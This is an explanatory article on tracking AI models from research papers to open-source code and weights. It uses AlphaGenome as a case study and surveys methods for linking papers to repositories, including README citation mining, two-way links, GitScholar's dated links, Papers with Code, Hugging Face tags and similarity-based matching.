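# Tracking AI models from research papers to open-source code

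## What is tracked, and why it matters

AI researchers usually announce a new model in a paper. The paper describes how the model works, sometimes in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but running the model takes code. The researchers may publish that code, other people may write their own version from the paper, or nobody may publish any. Tracking AI models from papers to open-source code (code that anyone may read, change and pass on) means finding out, for each model, whether such code exists, who wrote it and when it appeared. Catalogues such as Papers with Code recorded many matches between papers and code, and software can suggest other likely matches.

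AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how DNA behaves in a cell, went most of the way from paper to open code in under nine months. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) announced it in *AlphaGenome* on 25 June 2025. The model takes up to a million DNA letters and predicts, for example, where genes start and how much RNA they produce. DeepMind published a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) and opened an API, which let scientists send DNA sequences to DeepMind's computers and get predictions back. DeepMind kept the model itself in-house and promised to release it later.

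Two days after the announcement, Phil Wang, a programmer outside DeepMind who uses the name lucidrains online, opened a repository for a rewrite of AlphaGenome. A repository is a public folder of code with its full history of changes, usually on the website GitHub. The date comes from *lucidrains/alphagenome*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms, an open index of repositories. That is only when the repository was created, and it may well have been empty. A later packaged version, listed on PyPI's *AlphaGenome* page (PyPI is the public index from which Python programmers install software), was not yet equivalent to the original. It was still tagged "wip", for work in progress, and came without trained weights, the numbers that a model learns from data. It also had room for only 259,459,534 weights, while the original has about 450 million.

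DeepMind released its own code and weights for AlphaGenome on 28 January 2026, 217 days after the announcement. Until then, the model was available only through the API, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). The peer-reviewed paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, by Avsec, Latysheva, Cheng and colleagues, came out in *Nature* on the same day as the release.

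Within weeks, Xinming Tu, a contributor to Wang's repository, had changed its design to match the official code so that it could load DeepMind's weights. On 10 March, Tu and five others published genomicsxai's *Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch*, which describes a separate translation of the official code from JAX, the programming framework DeepMind used, into PyTorch, another framework. The team compared the two versions layer by layer and found that the outputs differed by less than one part in 100,000.

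Some models are later added to a shared library, from which programmers can load many models in the same way. The company Hugging Face maintains one such library, Transformers. Hugging Face's *Mamba* page dates the release of Mamba, a design for language models, to 1 December 2023 and its addition to Transformers to 5 March 2024, 95 days later.

### What a release can contain

People use the word "model" for several different things, which causes much of the confusion in this subject. Hugging Face's *Loading models* distinguishes two of them. The architecture is the layers, the operations they perform and how they connect. A checkpoint is one set of weights for that architecture. BERT, an older language model from Google, is an architecture, and "bert-base-uncased" is one of its checkpoints.

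A model also has a small, easily overlooked configuration file that names its architecture family and gives its sizes, such as the number of layers. In ArthurZ's *mamba-790m*, a copy of Mamba on Hugging Face's site, the configuration file is 724 bytes and the weights are 1.59 gigabytes.

The code, the configuration file and the weights are not much use separately. A programmer with the code and the configuration file can build the model, but its weights start as random numbers, so its output is noise until someone trains it. The configuration file without the code only names the architecture and lists some sizes, though that may be all a tracker needs to identify the model family. Weights without the code are a very large table of numbers with no instructions for using them.

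A model also needs two other kinds of code, one for training and one for inference. Training code turns data into weights, but it is of little use without the data and hardware, which most people don't have. Hugging Face's *AlphaGenome* page lists 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for the first stage of training and 64 Nvidia H100 processors for the second. Inference code runs a finished model on new input. A geneticist with the weights and inference code can use AlphaGenome, but couldn't work out from them how DeepMind made it.

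One architecture can also have many sets of weights. The *AlphaGenome Encoder* page on Hugging Face offers versions of AlphaGenome trained further on laboratory data, including experiments in tobacco leaf and maize cells. These versions should count as one entry in a tally of architectures but as separate entries in a tally of downloadable checkpoints.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) gives a much longer list of parts, with 17 components in three classes. Each class includes everything in the classes below it.

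| Class | Components it adds | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Using, studying, changing and redistributing the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Testing the producer's claims, debugging, adding functions |
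| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; weights from intermediate stages of training; metadata (optional) | Reproducing and inspecting the whole development |

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and a data card does the same for a dataset.

White and colleagues distinguish completeness, which is how many parts of a model are released, from openness, which is whether each part has a licence that lets people use it freely. If a class requires a part, releasing that part under a restrictive licence disqualifies the model from the class, except for training datasets, which may have any licence. AlphaGenome, for example, does not qualify even for Class III because its weights are for non-commercial use only, although its code is under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, and DeepMind also released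 nearly all of the training data. This classification is useful to a company deciding whether it may build a product on AlphaGenome, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone outside DeepMind can run the model, so a tracker does better to record the licence separately.

### How a repository relates to a paper

An official implementation is code that one or more of the paper's authors released. An independent implementation is code that other people wrote from the paper. A fork is a copy of an existing repository, which GitHub users can make with one click. A fork of the official code adds nothing until its owner changes something. A paper may also mention a repository only because its authors used it as a tool or studied it.

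In practice, some implementations are only partly independent of the official code. Wang's AlphaGenome began as an independent implementation but ended up following the official code. The genomicsxai version is a port, which its makers wrote themselves but from DeepMind's code instead of the paper. A third version, on PyPI's *AlphaGenome_PyTorch* page, mixes direct ports with parts that its developer rebuilt from pseudocode in the preprint. Code from before 28 January 2026 is better evidence of whether the paper alone was enough to rebuild AlphaGenome, because after that date developers could copy the official code.

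A program that counts links can easily count mentions as implementations. Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, collected 3,449 links from about ten thousand papers and sorted them by hand. Only 309 led to repositories made by the papers' own authors, and some of those held data instead of tools. Another 1,532 led to other people's projects. Guava, a Google programming library, appeared in ten papers. A program that treated Guava as the implementation of those papers would link all ten to code unrelated to their ideas, and wherever the library was older than the paper, it would record the code as coming out before the idea.

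Forks inflate the count in a different way. Wang also rewrote Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and Ecosyste.ms' *lucidrains / imagen-pytorch* entry shows 783 forks of it. The fork in Ecosyste.ms' *mbilalai / imagen-pytorch* entry has the original's exact description, no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and no new code since about when it was created. A search by description could therefore return hundreds of "implementations" of Imagen that are all the same one. Excluding repositories labeled as forks helps, but some copies have no label. Ecosyste.ms' *simplelifetime / imagen* entry has the description "imagen implemented from imagen_pytorch" and no sign that GitHub labels it as a fork.

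Tracking by name is also unreliable. In early 2026 the package name "alphagenome-pytorch" passed from Wang's code to the genomicsxai code. The two projects are unrelated, as the genomicsxai developers point out on PyPI's *AlphaGenome PyTorch* page. Wang's GitHub page was down by 2 March. A tracker that followed the name would combine the first project's start date with the second's accuracy, and wrongly report that a faithful version of AlphaGenome existed two days after the announcement.

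Researchers who build software to find paper-code links need a way to score these mistakes. Suppose that ten true links exist and a program proposes eight, of which six are right. Precision is the share of proposed links that are right, here 6/8, or 75%. Recall is the share of true links that the program found, 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

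which comes to about 67%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a program can't earn a good score by proposing everything in sight. Take the crudest possible rule for Alrashedy and Binjahlan's links, that every repository in a paper belongs to its authors. Recall among those links is 100%, since the rule leaves nothing out. Precision is 309 out of 1,841, or 17%. An ordinary average of the two would be a respectable-looking 58%, and F1 is 29%.

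### Who wants to know

Trackers try to find out whether a published model has open code, how faithful that code is to the paper, and how soon after the paper it appeared. Different people care about different questions.

Researchers checking a result care most about faithfulness. The genomicsxai team wrote that "small implementation differences can silently change scientific conclusions". In their test case, they used the port to predict how a mutation found in leukaemia affects a gene called TAL1. That prediction depends on what the code does, even if the paper describes something different.

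A firm choosing a model needs to know whether code and weights exist and whether it may use them. This information is often missing. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. Restrictions can also carry over to models built on the original. The plant versions of AlphaGenome remain under DeepMind's non-commercial terms, however much work their makers put in.

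Government officials who worry about a capability, or hope to keep a lead in it, want to know how quickly it spreads beyond its inventors after publication. According to White and colleagues, nobody can later withdraw access to an open model or monitor its use. If so, the day working weights appear matters much more to a government than the day somebody creates a GitHub repository.

### Two delays

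That difference calls for two measurements. Implementation delay is the time from a paper's first public version to the first public code that implements it. Equivalence delay is the time from a model's announcement to the release of a downloadable model that performs as well on stated tests.

For AlphaGenome, the first clock shows at least two days, but the exact figure depends on when Wang's folder first contained real code. The start date is also slightly uncertain, because the preprint's address on the server bioRxiv contains two dates, 25 June and 27 June. The second clock shows 217 days. Part of the gap exists because a skilled programmer can write out an architecture from a good description in days, while weights of equal quality require data, chips and a successful training run.

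But the 217 days measure DeepMind's release schedule more than anyone's difficulty in catching up. The genomicsxai port matched the original by loading DeepMind's weights, and Wang's repository added support for loading them too. Neither project had to train an equal model from scratch, so neither shows how long that would have taken. It might not have taken long, since Avsec and Latysheva put the training of a single model, before a final compression stage, at four hours. Outside labs had little reason to try, because an API was open to academics and a release was on the way. Outsiders did train their own versions of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3, so those cases are better guides to how long a published capability stays out of reach when its inventors keep the weights.

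## Links recorded in papers, repositories and catalogues

Measuring either delay requires knowing which repository belongs to which paper. One person can work that out for AlphaGenome in an afternoon. But arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their preprints, holds more than half a million AI papers, so a program has to match those to their repositories. The easiest evidence for it to use is a link that somebody has already written down. Authors give repository addresses in their papers, programmers cite papers in their repositories, and catalogues such as Papers with Code gathered links from both.

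### Repository addresses in papers

A program that starts from the paper can search for links in either the PDF or the LaTeX source. Most computer scientists write in LaTeX, a markup language that typesetting software converts to PDF, and arXiv distributes the LaTeX files as well. LaTeX is easier to search because a web address usually appears unbroken inside a command. In a PDF, an address that runs past the end of a line is extracted in two pieces, and a program may keep only the first. Many PDFs also store the full address as a clickable link, which a program can collect separately.

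Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni (2026), in *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph*, looked for the main code repository in each of 102 reports published by SIGMOD, a database conference, on attempts to reproduce its papers. Their program searched the text and stored links using regular expressions (patterns for matching text) that looked, roughly, for the name of a code-hosting site followed by an owner and a project. It then ranked the addresses by how often each appeared and whether it contained a telltale word such as "artefact". To check the results, the researchers had a language model identify the main repository in each report without access to the program's choice, then inspected every disagreement by hand. The program was right for 90 of the 102 reports (88%). Most of the errors came from addresses that a line break or a bug had cut short. Ordinary papers would probably be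 harder, because these reports are written partly to document the code.

The program also has to recognise when different addresses lead to the same repository. Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni converted every address to lower case, removed a leading "www." and a trailing ".git", and shortened links to subfolders or discussion threads to the address of the repository's main page.

That last step, cutting a link back to the repository's main page, can cause trouble in ordinary papers because it makes a citation of one bug report look like a link to the whole project. In *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers*, Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues (2020) found 1,641 links to GitHub in 2,032 papers from seven leading software engineering journals and conferences. Only 990, or 60%, led to software repositories. Another 193 led to issues, the pages where users report bugs,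 100 led to data and 28 led nowhere.

The program must then identify which address, if any, leads to the paper's own code. A paper on a new image model might link to its authors' repository, two competing models and the library used to draw the graphs. Alrashedy and Binjahlan counted about five projects by other people for every one by a paper's own authors. Simple programs look for a nearby phrase such as "our code is available at", and some newer projects use a language model to choose an address based on the passage.

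For papers in a few journals, there is no need to guess which repository belongs to which paper. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, whose reviewers assess the code, requires a repository address with every submission. Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni got 3,545 pairs of papers and repositories from it with hardly any gaps, though a few authors had entered the address of the folder that held the paper's text. Links from such journals are about the most reliable available, but AI researchers seldom announce models there.

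### Paper references in repositories

A reader can also start with the code and look for the paper. Most repositories have a README, the text file that GitHub displays on the repository's front page, and programmers who implement a paper often cite it there.

Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues listed more than ten million GitHub repositories from 2014 to 2018, in seven programming languages, and ran this search on the 4.8 million whose READMEs they could obtain. They had chosen READMEs after a trial on 3,500 repositories, which found 72 files with genuine references to papers. Only nine of those files were READMEs and at least 31 were code files, so a README search misses many references. But a README is the better place to learn which paper a repository is about, because it usually describes the whole project, while a citation in a code file often concerns a single function.

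Their program looked for three kinds of text:

- arXiv's web address;
- a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher gives an article, either as a link or as a labelled field;
- the opening of a BibTeX entry, such as "@article{". BibTeX is the format in which LaTeX users store references, and many programmers paste an entry into the README so that others can cite them.

These patterns matched 20,278 READMEs, or 0.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for Python, the main language of AI research, and 0.01% for PHP, a language for building websites.

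Looser patterns would have found more papers but also more false matches. Links ending in ".pdf" appeared in another 9,880 READMEs, but one of the researchers opened 50 of them and found that 38 did not lead to papers. Addresses of other publishers and paper sites appeared in another 3,734 READMEs, and only four of the 50 checked were wrong. By leaving these addresses out, the team missed about 3,400 READMEs with real references and tilted the results towards machine learning, where nearly everyone uses arXiv.

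The team then read a random sample of 377 matching READMEs by hand. Four researchers coded the first 30 separately, repeating this until they agreed almost perfectly, and one of them coded the rest. Of the 377 READMEs, 344 cited a paper, 18 cited only data and 15 cited neither, mainly because their BibTeX entry was for the repository itself. The patterns therefore had a precision of 91% for finding READMEs that cite any paper. Five of the 344 papers were behind a paywall, which left 339 for closer study.

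In 136 of those 339 cases, or 40%, the repository's owner was an author of the paper. In more than half, the owner was somebody else. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues describe the second group as people who had implemented other researchers' papers, but their coding doesn't establish this because it sorted repositories by owner. A project that used a published model as one component, or cited the paper as background, would be in the same group as a faithful reimplementation. The 40% is a share of repositories and doesn't show how many papers have official code, since a popular paper can have one official repository and a hundred unofficial ones.

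Even an exact identifier can lead to the wrong paper. When Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues ranked papers by the number of repositories they appeared in, nearly all the top papers were famous works on deep learning. The paper that introduced ResNet, an image-recognition network, came first with 207. Tied for ninth place, with 110, was a paper on sorting integers that other academics had cited seven times. The researchers took it for a rare paper with more influence in practice than in academia, but the repositories much more likely referred to Mask R-CNN, a well-known model for outlining objects in photographs, whose arXiv number had lost its final zero. The study prints the sorting paper's arXiv number one digit short, and adding a zero at the end gives the number of Mask R-CNN. Software that reads arXiv numbers as decimals drops final zeros. This mix-up would also explain why 104 of the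 110 repositories were in Python.

### Links in both directions

A paper and a repository probably belong together if the paper contains the repository's address and the repository's README cites the paper. A link in only one direction is weaker evidence, because a paper may link to somebody else's tool and a README may mention a paper in passing. Garijo, Arroyo and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Paper-Repository Tracing in Software Engineering*, built a program that looks for these two-way links. It found more than 1,400 pairs in more than 14,000 PDF and LaTeX files from arXiv's software engineering section.

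Many of those papers presumably have no code, so the one-in-ten figure doesn't measure how many true pairs the rule discards. The hand-coded sample from Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues gives a better idea. Of the 136 papers whose authors owned the repository, 62 linked back to it and 57 did not. The other 17 apparently linked to a different repository or to a dead page. If all 136 are true pairs, a rule that requires links in both directions would find 62 of them, a recall of 46%.

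One likely reason is that authors often post the paper first and tidy up the code later, and adding a line to a README is much easier than posting a new version of the paper. In the same sample, 84% of the papers had no new version after the README cited them. Papers that link to their code tend to be the ones whose code was ready, or nearly ready, on the day of publication. A tracker that accepts only two-way links will therefore find mostly quick releases and underestimate implementation delay.

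The rule also excludes nearly all independent implementations, because the papers could not link to code that did not yet exist. DeepMind's preprint, for example, appeared before Wang's rewrite. Software that compares the content of papers and code can match some of these implementations to their papers.

Two-way links are occasionally wrong, too. For example, a team might train a model with a popular image library and give the library's address in its paper. The library's maintainers might then add the paper to a list in their README of papers that used the library. The paper and the library now link to each other, but the library doesn't implement the paper. A tracker can catch many of these cases by checking whether the repository is much older than the paper, or whether its README cites dozens of papers.

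So the two-way rule is a good way to collect a clean set of official repositories, for instance for testing other matching software. To find independent implementations, a tracker generally has to start from one-way links in READMEs and check what each repository contains.

### Dating a link

The current version of a README doesn't show when a link was added. GitHub keeps every earlier version, but some READMEs have hundreds, and opening them all for every repository would take far too long. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the date without opening every version.

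GitScholar is a dataset from researchers at Huawei that links about 444,000 repositories to a collection of about 558,000 AI papers. Guandalino and colleagues searched GitHub for every repository whose README contained the word "arxiv". They extracted the arXiv numbers with regular expressions, then dated each one with a binary search of the README's history. The program compares the arXiv links in two versions of the README. If the links differ, it opens a version in between and repeats the comparison on each half. If they are the same, it skips the versions in between, on the assumption that the links did not change.

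Take an invented README with 17 versions. The developer added a link to paper A in version 6 and left it there. The developer also added a link to paper B in version 11 and deleted it in version 14. If the program always opens the middle version, the search goes like this:

| Versions compared | Links in the earlier one | Links in the later one | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 17 | None | A | Open version 9 |
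| 1 and 9 | None | A | Open version 5 |
| 1 and 5 | None | None | Skip versions 2 to 4 |
| 5 and 9 | None | A | Open version 7 |
| 5 and 7 | None | A | Open version 6 |
| 5 and 6 | None | A | Record that A arrived in version 6 |
| 7 and 9 | A | A | Skip version 8 |
| 9 and 17 | A | A | Skip versions 10 to 16 |

The program finds the right date for paper A after opening six of 17 versions. It skips more versions when the history is longer, and opens only about a dozen for a README with 1,000 versions and one change. Collecting the whole dataset still takes about a month because GitHub limits how fast anyone may send requests.

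But the program misses paper B. Versions 9 and 17 contain the same links, so it skips the versions between them, including the three that cited B. The shortcut can also produce a date that is too late. If the developer had added the link to A in version 2, deleted it in version 4 and restored it in version 6, the program would find no link in versions 1 and 5, skip the versions between them and again choose version 6.

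Wrong dates of this kind are probably rare. In the sample that Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues coded, 92% of the references never changed after the developer added them. But the sample contained only references that had survived, so it doesn't measure how many links were added and later removed, like the one to paper B.

Even a correct date for the link may not show when the code was written. A programmer can open a repository, cite the paper on the first day and spend three months writing the model. With official code, the link often comes late because the repository exists before the paper has an arXiv number to cite. GitScholar also records when each repository began, which helps, but neither date establishes when a working implementation first appeared.

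The dataset covers a large share of AI papers. Guandalino and colleagues checked whether papers that appeared on arXiv between June 2024 and June 2025 were cited in any README within a year. Among AI papers, 77% had been cited in at least one README, as had almost all of the most cited 1%. In physics, nearly half of the most cited papers had no mention on GitHub.

Guandalino and colleagues counted mentions, so their figure doesn't mean that 77% of AI papers have open code. A README that lists 300 recent papers on image generation counts as a mention of all 300, and a README that says the project uses a training trick from another paper counts as a mention of that paper. Highly cited papers appear in more reading lists and bibliographies, so nearly all of them would be mentioned even if few people had implemented them. Mentions were enough for the team's purpose of predicting citations. Adding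 GitHub activity to their model improved its picks of the 1,000 papers with the most citations after a year by up to 12 percentage points.

The other 23% may be more useful to a tracker. If no README has cited a paper's arXiv page after a year, an independent implementation on GitHub is unlikely, though the implementation's README might give only the paper's title or link to the journal. The 77% are dated candidates whose code somebody still has to look at.

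### Papers with Code and its successors

For several years, Papers with Code did much of the work of finding code for papers. Robert Stojnic was one of its creators, according to Coursera, and Meta later acquired the site. It showed each paper next to the repositories that implemented it, along with leaderboards of test results. Software scanned papers and GitHub for links, and volunteers could add or correct entries by hand, as on Wikipedia.

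The catalogue's file of links has one row for each pair of paper and repository. Yes-or-no fields record whether the paper mentions the repository, whether the repository mentions the paper, and whether the repository is official. These fields make the file far more useful than a list of mentions, but a repository without the official flag may be either an independent implementation or official code that nobody had marked. The file has no dates for the links, so anyone measuring delays must get the dates from GitHub.

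Official code is not always written only by the paper's authors, so the official flag does not show who did the programming. Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, trained a language model to match authors' names with programmers' accounts. On test pairs it had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 95%. They found that 28.6% of the articles they analysed had at least one code contributor who was not an author. Some of these people may be authors whom the model failed to recognise, but probably not most of them.

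Research on paper-code links came to depend heavily on Papers with Code. Brown and colleagues combined it with three publishers' records to get 138,596 pairs, of which 129,615 (94%) came from Papers with Code. The total excludes 24,696 pairs in which a paper had several repositories or a repository had several papers. Removing these was sensible for a study of who gets credit for code, but it would be a bad idea for a study of how models spread, because it would drop papers that several outside teams have implemented.

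Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA, which runs a competing leaderboard, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July in its page *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. The closure removed the leaderboards and the maintained API that other programs used to read the catalogue. Anyone can still download the data from an archive on GitHub, but nobody updates it. At about the same time, Hugging Face launched Trending Papers, a feed of papers with links to their code. It ranks papers by how many stars their repositories have gained recently, so it helps readers find new papers but is poorly suited to checking whether an obscure paper from 2021 has code.

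The frozen data is still a good source for older papers, but it is less complete for those published shortly before the closure. Developers and volunteers had five years to write and record implementations of a paper from 2020, but only a few weeks for one from June 2025. AlphaGenome's preprint came out a month before the closure, so the archive can't contain the code that DeepMind released the following January. A count of implementations by year of publication would show a sharp fall in 2025, much of it caused by the closure.

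Niels Rogge, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, revived Papers with Code. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (24 May 2026), Rogge wrote that the new site had gone up a week earlier. In *Reviving Papers with Code* on the forum Hacker News, Rogge, writing as nielz_r, explained that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards. Rogge was personally verifying the results at that stage, and the agents had so far covered only well-known papers with leading results, such as those on the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 language models.

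The site has grown quickly since, and Rogge's later post, *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, describes a search engine over more than 110,000 papers. One person can't have checked the code for all of those, and a paper's presence in the index doesn't show that anyone checked its code. The old and new catalogues also share a name, so a study that cites "Papers with Code" now has to specify which one it used.

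The new site's future is also uncertain. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, as Nusca (2026) reported in *It's official* on 4 September. Nvidia may well keep the catalogue going, but Rogge says maintenance of the original stopped after Meta acquired it, so anyone who relies on the new one would be wise to save dated copies.

Catalogues that agents help to compile also need clear definitions of what a link means. In *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) compiled records of 101 papers and 139 repositories about AI systems that do research. Agents drafted the records, and the two researchers settled disputed cases. The catalogue included 212 links between a paper and a "related" repository. When the researchers checked the full text of seven papers, they found a mention of the repository for only 3 of 29 such links. The rest reflected a judgement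 that the paper and the repository covered the same area of the field. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin disclose this, and they record a paper's own code and shared authorship as separate types of link. If they had stored all three types simply as "links", a later user could easily have mistaken the 212 related repositories for implementations of the papers.

### Paper tags on Hugging Face

Links on GitHub lead to code, which may come without weights. People publish the weights themselves on Hugging Face's main site. When a model card there links to a paper on arXiv, the site extracts the paper's number and adds it to the model's page as a tag. Clicking the tag shows every other model that has it, so a tracker can quickly get from a paper to files that people can download and run.

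These tags also record mentions, and some are uninformative. Hugging Face's template for model cards links to a 2019 paper by Lacoste and colleagues on estimating the carbon emissions of machine learning. Users who leave the template unchanged therefore publish models tagged with that paper, whatever the model does. A program that treated tags as implementations would count the paper among the most widely implemented in AI.

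A paper's tag can also include models derived from the original. Someone who trains BERT further on film reviews will probably cite the BERT paper, so the paper's tag covers both the original checkpoints and many later ones. That is fine for measuring how widely people use an architecture, but to date the first release, a tracker needs the oldest upload that contains the model described in the paper.

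A model may have been public before even its oldest upload to Hugging Face. In the talk *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (2026), Rogge describes a program that looks for papers whose authors keep their models or datasets elsewhere and opens a GitHub issue suggesting a move to Hugging Face. Most replies were positive, and the makers of PaddleOCR, which reads text in images, moved their models, which were already available elsewhere. The upload date on Hugging Face is therefore the latest date on which a model could have become public, and a careful tracker would check the project's GitHub page for an earlier release.

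### Identifiers that survive a move

All these links depend on addresses, and addresses stop working when owners rename a repository, delete it or move it to another site. Carlin and Rainer (2025), in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK*, cite an analysis of 2.6 million articles in which 94% of the links to code-hosting sites still worked. Their own findings were much worse. They examined 8,988 pieces of software that researchers had reported to the UK's public research funder. A quarter of the entries had no link, and only 55% had one that worked when a program tried it. (Some of the failures were sites that block programs, so a person with a browser would do a little better.)

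Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria started with UNESCO, tries to keep a copy of all public source code. By December 2025 it held more than 27 billion different files from over 421 million projects, according to Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni. When the hosting sites Google Code and Gitorious closed, the archive saved full copies of their repositories. Its coverage of research code is still far from complete, since the analysis that Carlin and Rainer cite found only 68% of the linked repositories in the archive.

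The archive gives each item an identifier called a SWHID, which became an international standard in 2025. Unlike a web address, which gives the code's location, a SWHID is calculated from the code itself. A hash function turns the contents of a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. A folder's identifier is calculated from the identifiers of its files, and the identifier of a whole version is calculated from its folders. Anyone with a copy of the code can repeat the calculation to confirm that it matches the archived code, wherever they got it.

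SWHIDs remove some of the confusion over names for people tracking models. If the record had included a SWHID for each of the two projects called "alphagenome-pytorch", readers could have told them apart. If the archive had saved a copy of Wang's code before the GitHub page went down, the code would have stayed available.

Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni have begun to attach these identifiers to papers in Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit. They gathered 4,397 pairs of papers and repositories from three software journals and the SIGMOD reports. Only 82 of the repositories were already in Wikidata. They asked Software Heritage to archive the code, found a SWHID for 4,244 of the pairs and created 4,182 software entries, each linked to its paper. Papers and software have separate entries because one paper may present two programs and an article's licence often differs from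 that of its code. The researchers' program still recognises repositories mainly by their addresses, so it can miss a project that has moved to another host. They plan to match by SWHID instead.

Software Heritage's archive can also help date a model's first implementation. GitHub's creation date may be that of an empty repository, and developers can alter the dates in a repository's history. Software Heritage records the date of each visit, so an archived copy proves that the code existed by then. The first implementation must therefore have appeared between the creation of the repository and the first archived copy that contains the model. That range is narrower if the archive visited soon after the code was added.

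## Predicting links that nobody recorded

A programmer might rebuild an image model from its paper and post the code, describing it in the README only as a "fast image generator in PyTorch". If the researchers never hear of the code, the paper won't link to it either, and a search for web addresses and arXiv numbers will miss the pair. Software can still propose the match by comparing the subject matter of the paper and the README.

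Before predicting a link, it's worth checking that it is really missing, because search engines overlook some published links. Chen (2025), in *Can We Find the Code?*, searched Google Scholar for 25 Elsevier papers that contained GitHub links, using the start of each title plus the word "GitHub". The search missed about half of them. It found eight of the ten papers with a link in the main text, but only about a third of those with a link in the data and code availability section, which is meant for such links.

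### Comparing two texts

The usual way to compare a paper with a repository is to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths keeps a long README from scoring higher just because it is long.

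The simplest vectors are word counts. Suppose a paper presents an image generator that differs from earlier ones by using wavelets, a way of splitting a picture into coarse and fine detail. One repository holds a rival model and has a wordy README, while another implements the paper but has a terse one.

| Text | "image" | "diffusion" | "wavelet" | Similarity to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's abstract | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
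| README of the rival model | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| README of the implementation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |

For the implementation, the dot product is 3×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 4 and the lengths are √14 and √2, so the cosine similarity is 4 / (√14 × √2) ≈ 0.76. The rival scores well above that. "Wavelet" is the only word that distinguishes the new model, but it gets no more weight than "image".

Many search programs give rare words more weight. If "wavelet" counts five times as much, the rival's score drops to 0.58 and the implementation's rises to 0.89. This helps only if the programmer put the rare word in the README.

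Newer programs use a neural network to turn a whole text into a vector of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they have no words in common, so the vector for "picture synthesis" is close to the one for "image generation".

Papers without Code, a free Python package and website, applies this idea to live searches of GitHub. The user enters a paper's DOI or arXiv number, and the tool fetches the title and abstract from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It extracts keywords, searches GitHub for them and ranks the results by how similar each README is to the abstract. The version on Libraries.io's *papers-without-code* page extracts the keywords with a small program called KeyBERT. According to the later README, *papers without code*, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

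The keyword search matters more than the ranking, because the ranking can't recover a repository that the search missed. According to the project's documentation, *papers_without_code package*, the output is a sorted list of similar repositories. The user still has to decide whether any of them implements the paper.

### Adding citations and stars

In *paper2repo*, Shao, Sun and colleagues (2020) supplemented the texts with data on which papers cite each other and which repositories the same users star. Of 540 GitHub users who had starred the official code for ResNeXt, an image-recognition network, 241 had also starred the same second repository. The two repositories are probably related, even if their descriptions don't show it.

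Their system, paper2repo, still begins with text. It represents each word as a vector that another program, GloVe, learned from Wikipedia. It slides a set of filters along a paper's abstract, looking at up to seven words at a time, and keeps only the strongest response from each filter. A filter tuned to phrases like "image classification" therefore gives the same result wherever the phrase appears. It processes the repository's short description in the same way, then adds vectors for the repository's tags, the keywords owners attach to their projects.

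Next come two graphs. In one, a line joins two papers if either cites the other. In the other, a line joins two repositories if they share an important keyword or if at least one user has starred both. (That is a generous rule. One enthusiast with 2,000 stars links all 2,000 repositories to each other.) A graph convolutional network then mixes each item's vector with those of its neighbours:

new vectors = ReLU(Â × old vectors × W)

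Â is the table of which items are linked, scaled so that items with many links don't dominate the rest. W is a set of weights learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has two such layers, so each vector includes information from items two links away.

At this point the vectors for papers and those for repositories are not comparable, because a separate network produces each set. Shao and colleagues connect them with "bridge papers", papers whose repository is already known. For each bridge pair they want

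1 − cosine similarity ≤ ε

where ε is a tiny number such as 0.001, so that the paper and its code land on almost the same spot. They build this into the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = (1 + C) × L

L penalizes ranking unrelated repositories close to or above related ones. C is the average of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 over the bridge pairs, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6, C is 0.2 and the loss is 20% higher than L alone. Multiplying keeps the two parts in proportion as L shrinks, but it also means that training may not reach the 0.001 target.

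The system also needs examples of good and bad matches, and nobody had labelled any, so Shao and colleagues derived them from GitHub users' behaviour. A paper's six good matches were its own repository and the ones most often starred by the same users. To get more examples, they also paired that repository with some papers that cite the bridge paper or that it cites. For bad matches, they drew 44 repositories at random.

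The researchers collected 59,404 computer science papers from 2010 to 2018, searched GitHub for their titles, and found 2,427 repositories. After cleaning, the full dataset had 32,029 papers and 7,571 repositories, with 2,107 bridge pairs.

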